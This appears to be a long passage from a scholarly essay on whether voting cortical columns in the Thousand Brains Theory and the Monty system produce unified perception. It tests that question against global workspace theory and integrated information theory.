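Even columns that sense the same object may have to agree on attributes such as its orientation and whether it is open or closed, as well as on what it is. Hawkins and colleagues describe how voting narrows down the possible objects, but columns would also need a way to agree on these other attributes. Voting on each attribute separately, the obvious method, can go wrong.

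Suppose three columns sense a container. Column 1 has settled on an upright, closed jar, column 2 on a tipped, open jar, and column 3 on an upright, open box.

| | Jar? | Upright? | Open? | Upright, open jar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Column 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Column 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Separate majorities of columns favour "jar", "upright" and "open", but every column rejects an upright, open jar. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this pattern the discursive dilemma. Their examples are courts and committees, where each member's views can be consistent while the majority views on different issues contradict each other. In 2002 they proved that no voting rule can guarantee a consistent result if it treats all voters and all issues alike.

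The combined answer may still be correct. If the object is an upright, open jar, each column has made only one mistake. Suppose that each attribute has two possible values, all eight combinations are equally likely at the start, and each column gets each attribute right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Given these three reports, an upright, open jar has a probability of about 51%, and each column's own answer has a probability of about 13%.

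The difficulty for the theory is that no column represents this answer, an upright, open jar. A hub could add up the votes and represent that jar itself, but in a column system the percept is supposed to be whatever the columns agree on. If the columns' evidence is weak, the votes may change column 1's answer to open, column 2's to upright and column 3's to a jar, so that all three represent the same thing. But if column 1's fingertip is resting on the lid, column 1 has strong evidence that the jar is closed and should not change its answer, so the columns will still disagree.

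People do sometimes perceive combinations of features that are not there. In experiments that Treisman and Hilary Schmidt published in 1982, people who saw coloured letters briefly while attending to something else sometimes reported a letter in the colour of its neighbour. These errors, which Treisman called illusory conjunctions, mix the features of different objects, whereas the three columns disagree about a single object. Separate votes could produce both kinds of error. Hawkins points out that some visual columns receive colour and others only black and white. If a blue X is next to a red T, most shape-detecting columns might respond to the X while most colour-detecting columns respond to the T. Separate votes on shape and colour would then give a red X.

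Monty largely avoids this for identity and pose because its modules vote on combinations of object, rotation and location, each with a single score. A vote for a tipped jar supports another module's jar hypothesis only if the two fit together in space, so it does not automatically support the hypothesis of an upright jar.

The Thousand Brains Project's documentation is less clear about rotation. According to *Use Pose for Voting*, modules did not send pose hypotheses when they voted as of late 2024. *Other Aspects*, a page from 2026, describes modules that share estimates of both object and pose. In the algorithm described in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, rotation affects the vote even if the sender never sends it, because the predicted location of the receiver's sensor depends on the rotation. The receiver's sensor should rule out most wrong rotations at that location, because the surface would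 face the wrong way.

Voting on combinations doesn't guarantee a winner either. If three modules each vote only for a different combination, the result is a tie. Monty's modules send scores for several hypotheses, which can break such a tie. Suppose each hypothesis also specified whether the object was open or closed, and each module gave 0.8 to its own top hypothesis, 0.6 to the upright, open jar, and 0 to everything else. The upright, open jar would win with a total of 1.8, against 0.8 for each top hypothesis, and this time all three modules would already have the winner as a hypothesis.

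Monty's hypotheses don't include whether an object is open or closed, though. It could learn an open jar and a closed jar as two objects, but if it did this for every attribute, the number of combinations would multiply, as von der Malsburg warned. In the brain, a further difficulty is that columns might vote on identity and orientation separately, because the theory assigns them to different layers and lateral connections typically join cells in the same layer. Connections inside each column could keep the two together, but the 2017 simulations did not test this, since their columns voted only on identity.

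### Several objects in one scene

If one column is sensing a cup and another its saucer, they should not agree on one object. The Thousand Brains Project's *Multiple Learning Modules*, a tutorial for Monty, introduces voting with neighbouring patches of the retina that fall on different parts of the same object. In an ordinary scene, something has to work out which patches fall on the same object before the columns vote.

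A sceptic on Numenta's forum raises this problem in *1000 Brains Theory Q&A*. Someone walks down a tree-lined path, moving their eyes and hearing several birds and insects at once, and the sceptic asks how the columns sort all this into a path, some trees and a bird on one of them. One of the theory's developers replies with an example in which the visual columns can't distinguish a cat from a dog, the auditory columns can't distinguish a cat from a bird, and all of them settle on "cat". This explains how columns combine evidence about one animal, but it assumes that the sight and the sound come from the same animal.

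Monty's geometry could help sort votes by object. If a module sensing the cup sends a vote to a module sensing the far edge of the saucer, the vote refers to a point in empty space and has no effect. This would work less well near where the cup and saucer touch, and it is unclear how it would apply to sounds.

Hawkins's own answer relies on attention: he proposes that the columns vote on only one object at a time. In his example, a person stands behind a car door. The columns that receive input from the person vote "person", and this result spreads to the columns whose view the door blocks, so they can predict the input they would receive without it. When attention shifts, the columns settle on "door" instead. Hawkins says we perceive both as present although we can attend to only one at a time. For the result to spread to the blocked columns, votes must be stronger than in the 2017 simulations,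 where lateral signals could not activate a cell that had no driving input of its own.

Each shift of attention also adds to a model of the surroundings. When someone looks from a chair to a table, the brain works out where the table is relative to the chair, and after a few glances it has a model of the room. At a family meal, a person who has looked around the table can close their eyes and point to the potatoes. If the dishes have moved since, the person will point to where they last saw the potatoes. *Object Based Attention Through Internal Gating* (2021) notes that people usually attend to several objects one after another, which supports Hawkins's account of the order of events.

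This better explains how people know where things are than why the cup and the saucer appear together. If perception is the consensus, and the consensus covers one object at a time, the rest of the scene at that moment has to come from memory. Hawkins may accept this, since he identifies awareness with storing and recalling the brain's recent states.

The hierarchical connections suggest another answer. In *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, a 2025 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Hawkins describes a room as a set of objects related to one another, much like the parts of a single object. A higher region could then represent the room while a lower region represents a chair in it. This seems to be the theory's most promising account of a scene. But the columns would then hold separate results for the room and the chair, and the hierarchical connections, rather than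 the vote, would join them.

The theory also needs a common space for separate objects. *Reference frames*, a reader's notes on Hawkins's book, describes visual "what" columns, which use coordinates attached to objects, and "where" columns, which use coordinates attached to the body. Without working "where" columns, a person could name a cup but not reach for it. Body-centred coordinates would place the cup beside the saucer and distinguish two identical cups by their positions. However, something would still have to match the "cup" in the "what" columns with its location in the "where" columns, which is another binding problem.

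Not everything in a scene is an object. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) describe a distinction in vision research between "things", which the brain picks out individually, and "stuff", such as textures and materials, which it represents by summary statistics. It is hard to say what columns receiving input only from a stretch of gravel, which is stuff, would vote for.

Most of this is still theory. In 2025, a researcher on the Thousand Brains Project said in *Help with space and poses* that Monty was aimed at recognising objects and their poses. The team was still developing the theory and software for composite objects, scenes and how objects behave.

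### Synchrony and attention as alternatives

Synchrony, one of the two rival binding mechanisms discussed earlier, is meant to solve the problem that voting leaves open. Cells that respond to the cup would fire within the same few milliseconds, and cells that respond to the saucer would fire together at a different moment. The brain could use this timing to group related activity and keep several objects apart at once. Timing could also control which columns influence each other's votes. If a column responded only to signals that arrived as it fired, columns sensing the cup would influence each other but not those sensing the saucer.

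Synchrony alone doesn't identify objects. It could group blue with curved, but some other process would have to recognise the cup, and voting does that well. Synchrony is also least convincing as a way to link vision and touch, where the Thousand Brains Theory most needs help, because visual and touch columns are centimetres apart, well beyond the few millimetres over which Scholte and de Haan allow for synchrony.

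The evidence for attention is better. In Treisman's account, attending to a location joins the features there, which fits the finding that people swap colours between letters when their attention is elsewhere. The Thousand Brains Theory could fit this finding too if some columns receive colour and others don't, because part of the joining would then have to happen between columns, where attention could affect it. If every column received both colour and shape and automatically paired them with a location, the two should stay together whether or not anyone attended to the letter.

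The two accounts could be combined if attention selected the columns that vote together. When people mentally group the parts of an object, activity in the visual cortex increases, and the increase spreads gradually over that object. This could mark the columns sensing the cup, so that their votes count for more with each other. Voting would then determine what those columns are sensing. Hawkins leaves room for this, since he thinks the thalamus helps the brain attend to larger or smaller parts of a scene but says that exactly how is not well understood.

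If this combination is right, voting contributes less to binding than Hawkins claims. Researchers could test how much less if they could weaken the lateral connections between colour columns and shape columns in an animal's visual cortex. If voting joins colour to shape, the animal should start to pair shapes with the wrong colours even while it is attending to them. If attention joins them by another mechanism, the animal should recognise shapes more slowly but still match them with the right colours.

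## Is the vote a global workspace?

Even if attention restricts the vote to one object, the result still has to reach the brain areas involved in speech, memory and planning. Hawkins proposes that the pattern the columns agree on spreads to such areas, and global workspace theory makes a very similar claim about all conscious contents. If the vote is a workspace in that theory's sense, a system of columns could have a single perspective without a master model.

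### Baars's workspace

Baars's workspace is usually compared to a theatre. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes contents competing for a small lit stage, and an audience of specialised modules that use whatever appears there. In Baars's account, these modules work in parallel and unconsciously. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini, in *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), divide the process into *uptake*, which determines what enters the workspace, and *broadcast*, which sends it to a wide range of modules for further processing.

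In global workspace theory, the main modules that receive the broadcast are perception, long-term memory, evaluation, attention and motor control. In *Global Workspace Dynamics*, Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013) compare the broadcast to a fire alarm. Nobody can know in advance exactly who will need to respond, so the signal goes to everyone, and each recipient interprets it according to local conditions.

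Global workspace theory describes a kind of availability that is closest to access unity. *From cacophony to hierarchy* notes that some people think the whole theory is only about access, which leaves open why a broadcast should come with any experience. Finding a workspace in a column system would therefore be good evidence of access unity, but evidence of phenomenal unity only if the theory also explains experience.

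### Ignition in a network of columns

Dehaene and Changeux turned Baars's idea into a hypothesis about neurons. They propose that certain cortical cells with long axons link the specialised processors in both directions. According to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, these workspace neurons are particularly dense in the prefrontal, temporoparietal and cingulate regions.

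Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, simulated a small part of such a network. The simulation was also built from columns, each with 80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory cells, but each column represented one stimulus instead of having models of many objects. The columns were arranged in four areas, one above another, with one column in each area for each of two stimuli. Connections ran up from each area to the next, and slower, more diffuse ones ran back down to all the lower areas.

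When Dehaene and Changeux stimulated an isolated column, it stopped firing at a high rate almost as soon as the stimulus ended. In the connected network, a very brief stimulus also produced only a short pulse, which travelled up through the areas and faded. But if the stimulus lasted long enough, the higher areas sent back enough activity to sustain the lower areas that had excited them, and the whole loop kept firing for 200 to 300 milliseconds. They call this sudden, self-sustaining spread of activity *ignition*. The stimulus needed to last about 5 milliseconds when the simulated brain was highly alert, 15 when it was less alert, and more than 30 at a still lower level of alertness.

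Near the threshold, ignition was all or nothing. Over 100 presentations of the same 15-millisecond stimulus, a first burst of firing usually appeared. The second burst, from returning top-down activity, was either strong or absent, with little in between. When Dehaene and Changeux disabled the top-down connections, the second burst disappeared, and activity again lasted only as long as the stimulus.

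The simulation supports the idea of ignition better than the idea of broadcast. Dehaene and Changeux say that in a fuller model the activity would spread beyond the highest areas and carry the stimulus's identity to many other processors, but their network has no such processors. The figure of 200 to 300 milliseconds also depends on their settings. Firing stops because the cells gradually become harder to excite, and when they removed that effect, the firing continued more or less indefinitely.

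### Why only one content wins

Columns for the two stimuli inhibit each other through connections five times as strong as the inhibitory connections within a column, so when one stimulus ignites, the cells for the other fall silent. If the second stimulus arrives during the ignition, its activity rises partway and then dies out. Dehaene and Changeux use this to explain the attentional blink, in which people who have just noticed one target miss another that follows it closely.

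An ignition could also start without a stimulus. It began in the highest area, spread downwards and blocked external stimuli. They suggest this is why people absorbed in thought can fail to notice something in plain view.

*Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates* quotes Baars's statement that "only one consistent content can be dominant at any given moment". Baars and colleagues think broadcasts interfere with each other, so only one can occur in any period of 100 to 200 milliseconds. They also think a conscious moment holds one to four unrelated items. This small capacity may be a drawback of global access. It also gives the theory its version of a single perspective, since the same few contents are available to all the specialised systems at any moment.

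A single content, such as a blue cup on a white saucer, can still be complex. According to Baars and colleagues, activity in several cortical maps first settles into one consistent pattern, a process they call binding, and the broadcast follows. The vote could therefore be the whole workspace, or only the binding that comes before a broadcast.

### Four indicators of a workspace

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed properties that would make an AI system a better candidate for consciousness according to various scientific theories. They returned to this approach in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2025. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) reproduces the four properties from the 2023 list that come from global workspace theory.

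The system must have **several specialised modules that can work in parallel**. The modules in both the 2017 model and Monty work in parallel, but they are not very specialised. The theory's examples of modules do different jobs, such as perceiving and remembering. In the 2017 model, every column did the same job for a different fingertip, and Monty is designed to use the same algorithm for every sense. An engineer could make Monty's modules more specialised than they were in the published experiments by connecting them to different kinds of sensor or teaching them different objects.

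A global workspace must have **limited capacity**, with a bottleneck and some way of selecting what gets through. Each column in the 2017 model keeps only about 40 cells active, which leaves room for roughly one object once the evidence is clear. But this limits each column separately, so a thousand columns could in principle represent a thousand objects. Monty's modules can leave weakly supported hypotheses out of their votes, which saves computation but does not make the modules compete for one shared place. They compete only over the choice of the next movement.

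Requiring a bottleneck may be too strict for machines. Chalmers argues in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) that brains have limited capacity and need a bottleneck to select information and avoid overload, while a high-capacity AI might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems without one. Such a system could arguably be conscious of much more than people are. If Chalmers is right, a column system could do without the bottleneck, but it would still have to make its information available to many subsystems.

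A global workspace must **broadcast its contents to all modules**. In the fully connected networks used for the voting experiments, every module's votes reach every other module. *The Thousand Brains Project* describes larger systems in which modules vote with each other only if they model some of the same objects, so a module that models only cutlery and one that models only garden tools would not exchange votes. Even a fully connected network has no workspace contents to broadcast unless something has first selected them.

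Finally, the system needs **attention that depends on its current state**, so that it can use the workspace to query one module after another in a complex task. For example, someone wondering whether a cup is theirs might look at its colour, try to remember where they left their own, and then feel for a chip in the rim. The 2017 model does nothing like this. Monty uses its current hypotheses to choose where to look, but it does so by directing a sensor to a part of the object, not by querying another module.

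Monty's developers have plans that come closer to a global workspace. In their example, a module that models how to become more alert sets the goal of making coffee. It passes this goal to a module that models the kitchen, which recruits a module that models the coffee machine. At the end of 2024, they were still building the hierarchical models this would need.

| Indicator | 2017 model | Monty |
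|---|---|---|
| Specialised modules in parallel | Parallel, hardly specialised | Parallel, with specialisation possible but little used |
| Limited-capacity workspace | No, only a limit within each column | No, except in the choice of movement |
| Broadcast to all modules | Votes reach all columns, but no selected content does | The same in the experiments, with separate voting groups in larger designs |
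| Attention that consults modules in turn | No | Not yet, though hypotheses guide the sensors |

### The case for counting the vote

The indicators might make a workspace sound more centralised than the theory requires. Baars and colleagues argue that no single anatomical hub could account for the range of things people are conscious of. They propose a "functional hub", a role that different parts of the cortex and thalamus can play at different moments. The sight of a single star on a dark night might arise mainly in the primary visual cortex, and the sight of a coffee cup within reach in a higher visual region. *Organizational closure through regenerative signaling as a possible basis for conscious awareness* also describes workspace theories as depending on distributed patterns of activity, unlike theories that depend on particular groups of neurons. The lack of a master column is therefore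 not in itself an objection to treating the vote as a global workspace.

Contents also win in a similar way. According to Baars and colleagues, conscious contents arise when several streams of input settle on a winner-take-all equilibrium. Such an equilibrium is an attractor, a state that a network reaches from many different starting points. In the 2017 model, the two columns that started with different candidates and both settled on object B reached such a state. Baars and colleagues add that workspace architectures in computing recruit many distributed specialists to resolve ambiguities together, which would also fairly describe voting.

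*Bayesian theories of consciousness* reviews proposals that ignition occurs when one hypothesis about the world has accumulated enough evidence. A learning module in Monty finishes under much the same condition, when its best hypothesis is far enough ahead of the others.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan asks, in *The brain's connective core and its role in animal cognition*, how an animal can combine brain processes in ways that nothing has prepared in advance. His answer, as summarised in *Graph measures in task-based fMRI*, is that a small number of highly connected, central regions, the *connective core*, carry communication between the others. In his account, brain processes compete, and coalitions of regions form one after another and determine what the animal does. Columns that settle on "cup" could be such a coalition.

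They would still need the right connections. Shanahan explains in *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity* that a network's layout and activity have to work together to produce a workspace. Shanahan and Wildie (2012), in *Knotty-Centrality*, define a measure for finding a connective core, a group of nodes that are densely linked to one another and central in the network. The fully connected networks of the voting experiments have no such group, because every module links directly to every other and none is more central than the rest. Hawkins suggests that columns in the brain link to a small random selection of other columns, which would not reliably create a core either.

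The real cortex is not wired at random, though. Shanahan and Connor, in *Modeling the Neural Basis of Cognitive Integration and Consciousness*, argue that a global workspace is likely to emerge in small-world networks, in which most links are local and a few long ones keep every part within a few steps of every other. So voting might take place in a brain that has a workspace for reasons other than voting. Hawkins's proposal that the agreed pattern spreads to areas for speech and short-term memory would fit this well, and it is the best reason to think that the brain, as his theory describes it, has a workspace. But neither the 2017 model nor Monty includes this spread.

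### Why the vote falls short

Voting and broadcasting are different ways of spreading information. In *The global neuronal workspace as a broadcasting network*, Wajnerman Paz (2022) distinguishes three tasks that a network can perform. In *gossiping*, each node starts with a different piece of information, and the nodes share what they have until they all have every piece. In *accumulation*, one node receives all the pieces. In *broadcasting*, one node sends a message to all the others.

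Voting is closest to gossiping, although the modules merge what they receive into their scores rather than keeping the pieces separate. Van de Maele and colleagues' system keeps running totals, which makes it a form of accumulation. Neither system selects one content and sends it to the rest. In Baars and colleagues' account, by contrast, every conscious event has a dominant source and a set of receivers.

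Broadcasting through a central relay would also need far fewer connections. If each column of a human neocortex had one link to the relay and one back, 300,000 links would be enough, compared with 22 billion for full voting. If the relay could pass on only one content at a time, it would be the bottleneck that the theory describes.

A larger difficulty is that votes are used only for recognition. According to *Are we ever aware of concepts?*, the neuronal workspace makes information available for purposes such as putting it into words, storing it in memory, planning and making decisions. Votes, by contrast, go only to other modules of the same type. If a touch module votes for "mug", a visual module may recognise the mug sooner, but the vote does not reach a system that could name the mug or decide to wash it.

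One reply is that the outcome of the vote does affect memory and planning, because a Monty module does more than recognise objects. It has a short-term store of recent observations, long-term models of objects, and a component that proposes goals. Once it has recognised the mug, it can add what it has just sensed to its own model of the mug and propose a movement. But each module uses its own version of the outcome for its own memory and proposals. If half the modules conclude that the object is a mug and the other half that it is a jug, their memories will be split in the same way.

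The vote doesn't prevent such a split. In the simulation by Dehaene and Changeux, the strongest inhibition runs between rival columns, so one content suppresses the others across the network. In the 2017 model, the cells for rival objects inhibit each other only within a column. If one group of columns senses a cup, another senses a saucer, and the groups don't vote with each other, both can settle without either suppressing the other. A module in Monty can even stop because none of its models matches the object, while the other modules continue. Hawkins's proposal that the columns vote on one object at a time would prevent the split, but only because attention would already have selected the object.

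Another objection is that lateral input in the 2017 model is only modulatory, so it can't spread a content to columns that don't already have some evidence for it. This objection is weakened by the fact that ignition also depends on input that amplifies existing activity. In the simulation by Dehaene and Changeux, top-down connections act through NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the voltage of the receiving cell. By their equation, the receptors conduct about three times as well when the cell is close to firing as when it is at rest. *Laminar Specificity of the Auditory Perceptual Awareness Negativity* suggests that apical amplification, in which input to a cell's upper branches strengthens its response to other input, could provide the ignition that workspace theory needs. Modulatory connections might therefore help sustain a content once it has some support.

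During a spontaneous ignition, activity spreads from the highest area down to columns that have received no stimulus. A column in the 2017 model stays silent in that situation, so a network of such columns could not start a spontaneous ignition. For example, it could not bring a cup to mind when there was no cup to sense.

On balance, the vote in both systems seems to achieve what Baars and colleagues call binding, but without the broadcast that should follow. The vote can get many modules to agree on one interpretation of an object, but nothing then selects that interpretation over others and makes it available to systems with different functions.

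### How to test for ignition

Agreement between modules is not enough to show ignition. The network would also need a threshold beyond which agreement spreads rapidly and sustains itself, and one agreement would have to prevent another from forming.

Monty does have a threshold, which is the lead a hypothesis must have before a module finishes. Experimenters choose this lead, and reaching it does not change the scores. In the simulation by Dehaene and Changeux, the threshold for ignition depends on the connections between areas and on how alert the network is, and nobody sets it directly.

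A small calculation suggests that Monty's votes may not produce a similar takeoff. Suppose two modules have identical scores that range from -3 to 3, and the best hypothesis leads the next by 0.3. Scaling the scores to between -1 and 1 shrinks the lead to 0.1. If every vote finds its exact match, one round of voting increases the lead in both modules to 0.4 and widens the range to between -4 and 4. Scaling reduces the new lead to 0.1, so the next round also adds 0.1. Without new sensor evidence, the lead would keep growing, but by the same amount each round. The change could be more abrupt if the modules left weak hypotheses out of their votes, so only an experiment can show whether a takeoff occurs.

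Researchers could run that experiment by giving several modules the same ambiguous observations a hundred times, with slight noise, and counting how many modules favour the eventual winner a few steps later in each run. If voting only accumulates evidence, the counts should cover the whole range. If there is ignition, they should form two clusters, one near zero and one near the total number of modules. Switching off the votes should remove the high cluster, just as disabling the top-down connections removed the second burst in the simulated brain.

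Another test is to remove the input. An ignited network keeps firing after the stimulus has gone. A learning module in Monty sends votes only at steps when it receives input, so if its cameras went dark, the voting would stop. Its scores would stay in memory, but stored scores are not self-sustaining activity. In the 2017 model, the output cells need driving input to fire, so it seems their activity should end when the fingers leave the cup. To test for competition, researchers could show one group of modules a cup and then another group a saucer. In a workspace, the cup should delay or block the saucer for a while.

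Tests in brains are harder to interpret. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* predicts that a word people consciously see will cause long-lasting activity in frontal and parietal areas and strongly increase two-way communication between distant sites. A word that a mask hides from awareness should cause at most a small, brief response there. But widespread voting could also increase two-way communication. Wajnerman Paz raises the same concern about evidence for the workspace in general, because efficient communication across the brain is compatible with processes other than broadcasting. He proposes tracing the direction of the signals, since a broadcast should branch out from its source like a tree. This would be much easier in Monty, where engineers can record every message and check whether the output of one module explains the changes in all the others.

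### Adding a workspace to a column system

Engineers have already proposed workspaces for other types of AI. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, which takes the theory to require a central hub in any conscious AI, cites a 2021 proposal by Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai to connect specialised neural networks through a shared code. Each network learns to translate its own code into the shared one and back, so a picture could be turned into a description and then back into a picture. The networks improve by reducing any difference between the original and the result. Attention determines which network's content enters the shared code.

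In 2025, Léopold Maytié, Roland Bertin Johannet and VanRullen combined a workspace of this type with an AI that learns by simulating the results of its actions. The AI needed less practice in its environment when it ran these simulations in the shared code, and it still performed well when one of its two sources of information was missing. A shared code could help column systems mainly by dealing with the private codes of the 2017 model. Each column would only have to learn to translate to and from the shared code, instead of learning how its own cells correspond to those of every other column.

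Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, AI systems in which a language model works with separate components for perception, memory and planning. The components share information as text, which can describe almost anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if global workspace theory is correct, these agents are either already conscious or might easily be made so. Their argument depends on treating the theory as an account of experience and not only of access. Unlike in Monty, components of a language agent that do entirely different things can use the same message.

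Monty would need relatively little rebuilding to have a global workspace. Its components already exchange messages in a standard format that includes a confidence value and the sender's identity, and different components can interpret the same message in different ways. For example, a learning module can treat a location as something sensed, while the motor system treats it as somewhere to go. But Monty lacks a component that selects one message, holds it for a few steps, and sends it to every module and to separate systems for memory, planning and speech.

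Suppose a robot with this extra component has two identical blue cups in front of it, and someone asks whether the one on the left is warm. A visual module reports a blue cup and its location. The workspace selects this message and sends it to the whole system. The motor system moves the gripper to that location, and a touch module there reports that the surface is warm. This message enters the workspace next, while the memory system keeps the first. The speech system has now received both messages. Because they share a location, it can answer that the cup on the left is warm, which it could not do from votes on identity alone.

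The choice of message would have to depend on what the robot was trying to do, as well as on each module's confidence. If the workspace always took the most confident module's message, as the motor system now does with goals, a module with a clear view of the table might win every time. Dehaene and Changeux say that a brain must select the stimuli relevant to its situation, but they left the systems that judge relevance out of their simulation.

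The workspace would not need any models of objects, because the learning modules would still do all the recognising. Engineers could therefore measure what the workspace adds by switching it off and leaving the voting on. The robot should recognise cups as quickly as before, but it should no longer be able to answer the question about the cup on the left.

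## Would integrated information theory count the voting columns as one system?

If integrated information theory is right, a column system would not need this extra component to have a single perspective. The theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, requires no broadcast or hub. The columns would form one conscious system if their causal powers as a whole could not be divided into the powers of separate parts, and if no overlapping set of units was harder to divide. This depends on the wiring between the columns, not on what the rest of the system does with their agreement.

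### From experience to causal power

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They start from the view that every experience must exist for the subject who has it and must be specific, unified, definite and structured.

Unity and definiteness matter most for columns. Unity means that someone who wakes up in a white bedroom sees the left and right halves of the room in a single experience. Albantakis and colleagues argue that nobody can coherently deny this, because anyone who tries to imagine a divided experience ends up imagining two unified ones. Definiteness means that the experience contains certain things and no others. It includes the whole visible room but not the wall behind the person's head. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) say that definiteness is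 the only one of these properties that isn't obvious from introspection, though they consider it a reasonable assumption.

The theory turns each property into a requirement for physical systems. It defines physical existence as the power to produce and undergo effects. A conscious system must have this power over itself and as a whole, and it must have a definite border. Albantakis and colleagues call this step an inference to a good explanation and don't claim to derive the requirements by logic.

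### How to find a complex

The calculation begins with a set of units, such as neurons or logic gates, and the probability of each possible next state given each possible current one. Ideally, a researcher would measure these probabilities by putting the system into every possible state and recording what followed. Because the probabilities cover more than the system's current state, a connection can contribute to the result even while it is carrying no signal.

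The next step is to cut the set into parts and replace the signals that cross the cut with random noise. If the system's current state gives some next state a probability p, and the cut lowers this to p′, the loss is

φ = p × log₂(p / p′).

For example, if the cut lowers an outcome's probability from 1 to 0.5, the loss is 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. If the cut leaves the probability unchanged or raises it, the loss is zero. The theory's unit is the "ibit", a bit weighted by a probability.

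A cut can block signals in just one direction, because a part that can't affect the rest, or can't be affected by it, doesn't belong to the whole. A network in which signals only move forward therefore scores zero. The calculation is also done backwards, from the current state to its likely cause, and the score is the smaller of the two results.

The cut that makes the least difference determines the score. To find it, Albantakis and colleagues measure each cut's effect relative to the number of links it could affect. Without this adjustment, the search would tend to split off single units and miss natural divisions, such as one between two large groups joined by only a few links.

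This score, small φ, determines which sets of units are conscious, so it comes first in deciding whether the columns form one subject. Capital Φ, calculated afterward, adds up the integrated information of all the causes and effects that the parts of a conscious set specify within it, together with the overlaps between them. The theory takes this total to measure the quantity of consciousness.

Exclusion then decides between overlapping sets. In one of Albantakis and colleagues' examples, a network of three units scores 0.13, but two of its units score 0.17 on their own, so those two are the complex. The third unit still influences them, but only from outside the complex. The search then continues among the remaining units, so no unit belongs to two complexes.

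A column could not be both a subject itself and part of a larger subject. Hurley's partial unity also seems impossible, since two experiences that shared only some of their contents would apparently need overlapping complexes. Global workspace theory has no equivalent rule. Albantakis (2025) points out in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that the theory offers no way to choose between a large workspace and a smaller one inside it.

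### Why the columns might form one complex

Voting columns meet the most basic condition, because the connections between them run in both directions. Lateral links that only modulate, as in the 2017 model, would also count, because they affect which cells fire.

The lack of a hub may even help the columns count as one system. The published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023) compares several networks of six units. In one, a single unit is a bottleneck between the other five. That network breaks up into one pair and four single units, because many different causes and effects are compatible with its current state. In another, which the paper calls a specialised lattice, the units have different but partly overlapping connections, and all six form one complex with a Φ of 11,452. A one-way ring is also a single complex, but its Φ is only 7.65 because it has little internal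 structure.

Global workspace theory, which requires a bottleneck, implies nearly the opposite. If engineers gave a column system a workspace built as one narrow physical relay, they might bring it closer to consciousness under global workspace theory without making it any more of a single subject under integrated information theory.

The theory also uses lattices in its account of how space feels. Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, describe the visual field as a canvas of countless spots, large and small. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* lists the relations that make such a canvas feel extended. Every spot overlaps itself, partly overlaps some others, includes some spots, lies inside others, and joins with connected spots to form larger ones.

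Haun and Tononi explain these relations with a grid of units, each linked to its neighbours in both directions. Dividing an unbroken patch of the grid always cuts a link, but a group with a gap can be divided there without cutting any. Only unbroken patches therefore contribute to the system's causal structure as wholes, and these patches overlap and nest in the same way as the spots. Barrett and colleagues count this as a notable achievement, because no other major theory has such an account.

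A voting network would not necessarily have this structure. If every column links to every other, any group of columns is unbroken, however far apart their patches of retina are. By Haun and Tononi's reasoning, nothing would distinguish near from far, so the columns could be one subject and still not experience an extended scene. Adding coordinates to the votes would not help, since they let the system calculate positions but don't determine how space feels. *Of maps and grids* makes a similar point about two simple visual systems that can both turn towards a bright dot. Fully explaining how they do this does not explain why people experience the dot as a region within an extended field.

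The real cortex has more than voting links. Albantakis and colleagues describe much of the cortex, especially towards the back, as a dense lattice of specialised units, which they consider the most plausible physical basis of human consciousness. That lattice might make the columns there form one complex even without voting.

Even the dense wiring inside each column could be compatible with a larger complex. Under the theory, a system's units could be anything from atoms to single neurons to groups of neurons, and the correct level of description is the one that gives the larger system the highest φ. A group of neurons can be one unit of that system as long as it is more integrated than any of its own parts. A column might therefore be a unit of a larger subject rather than a subject itself.

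### Why they might form many

The voting columns would count as one system only if the larger system scored higher on integrated information than any of its columns. A column is supposed to be a complete learning system with many internal connections, and Hawkins proposes that it links to only a small selection of other columns. One of the six-unit networks in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* has a similar design, with three pairs of units, strong links within each pair and weak links between pairs. The cuts that make the least difference run between the pairs, and the network splits into three complexes. If a network of columns split in the same way, IIT would count each column as a small subject, but not the network as a whole.

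The theory gives the same explanation for why the cerebellum seems to contribute nothing to consciousness, even though it has several times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex. The cerebellum's wiring is highly modular.

Columns could also divide less neatly. In the last of the six-unit networks, the whole scores 0.15 and four of its units score 0.27. Those four are the main complex, although an observer would see all six working together. Albantakis and colleagues suspect that the brain is divided in a similar way, with one large complex mainly at the back and many tiny ones elsewhere. If columns at the front of the brain vote with columns at the back, the conscious subject would include only some of the voting columns.

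Exclusion also makes the number of subjects depend on small differences. Suppose every column scores 0.27 and the whole network scores 0.26, so each column is a separate subject. An engineer then slightly strengthens the links between columns, and the network's score rises to 0.28. One subject now replaces thousands, although hardly anything has changed inside any column and the system recognises cups as it did before. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that exclusion makes a system's consciousness depend on matter outside it, a consequence that the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has criticised.

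A network with only the features of the voting models seems more likely to form many small complexes than one large one. The case for one large complex is stronger in the cortex, but it depends more on the lattice than on the voting.

### When three units vote

A toy example illustrates how agreement can reduce integration, though it covers only the effect side of the calculation. Three units, A, B and C, stand for three columns. Each has the value 1 ("cup") or 0 ("not a cup"). At every step, each unit takes the value that most of the three, including itself, had at the previous step.

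If all three units are at 1, they will certainly all be at 1 at the next step. If coin flips replace the signals from C to the others, A still has two votes for 1, its own and B's, so C's vote can't change the result. The same is true of B. The outcome is as certain as before, so the loss is zero and the three units are reducible. Smaller sets are reducible too. With C fixed at 1, A needs only one more vote and has its own, so it doesn't depend on B. When all three units agree, this network therefore contains no complex of any size.

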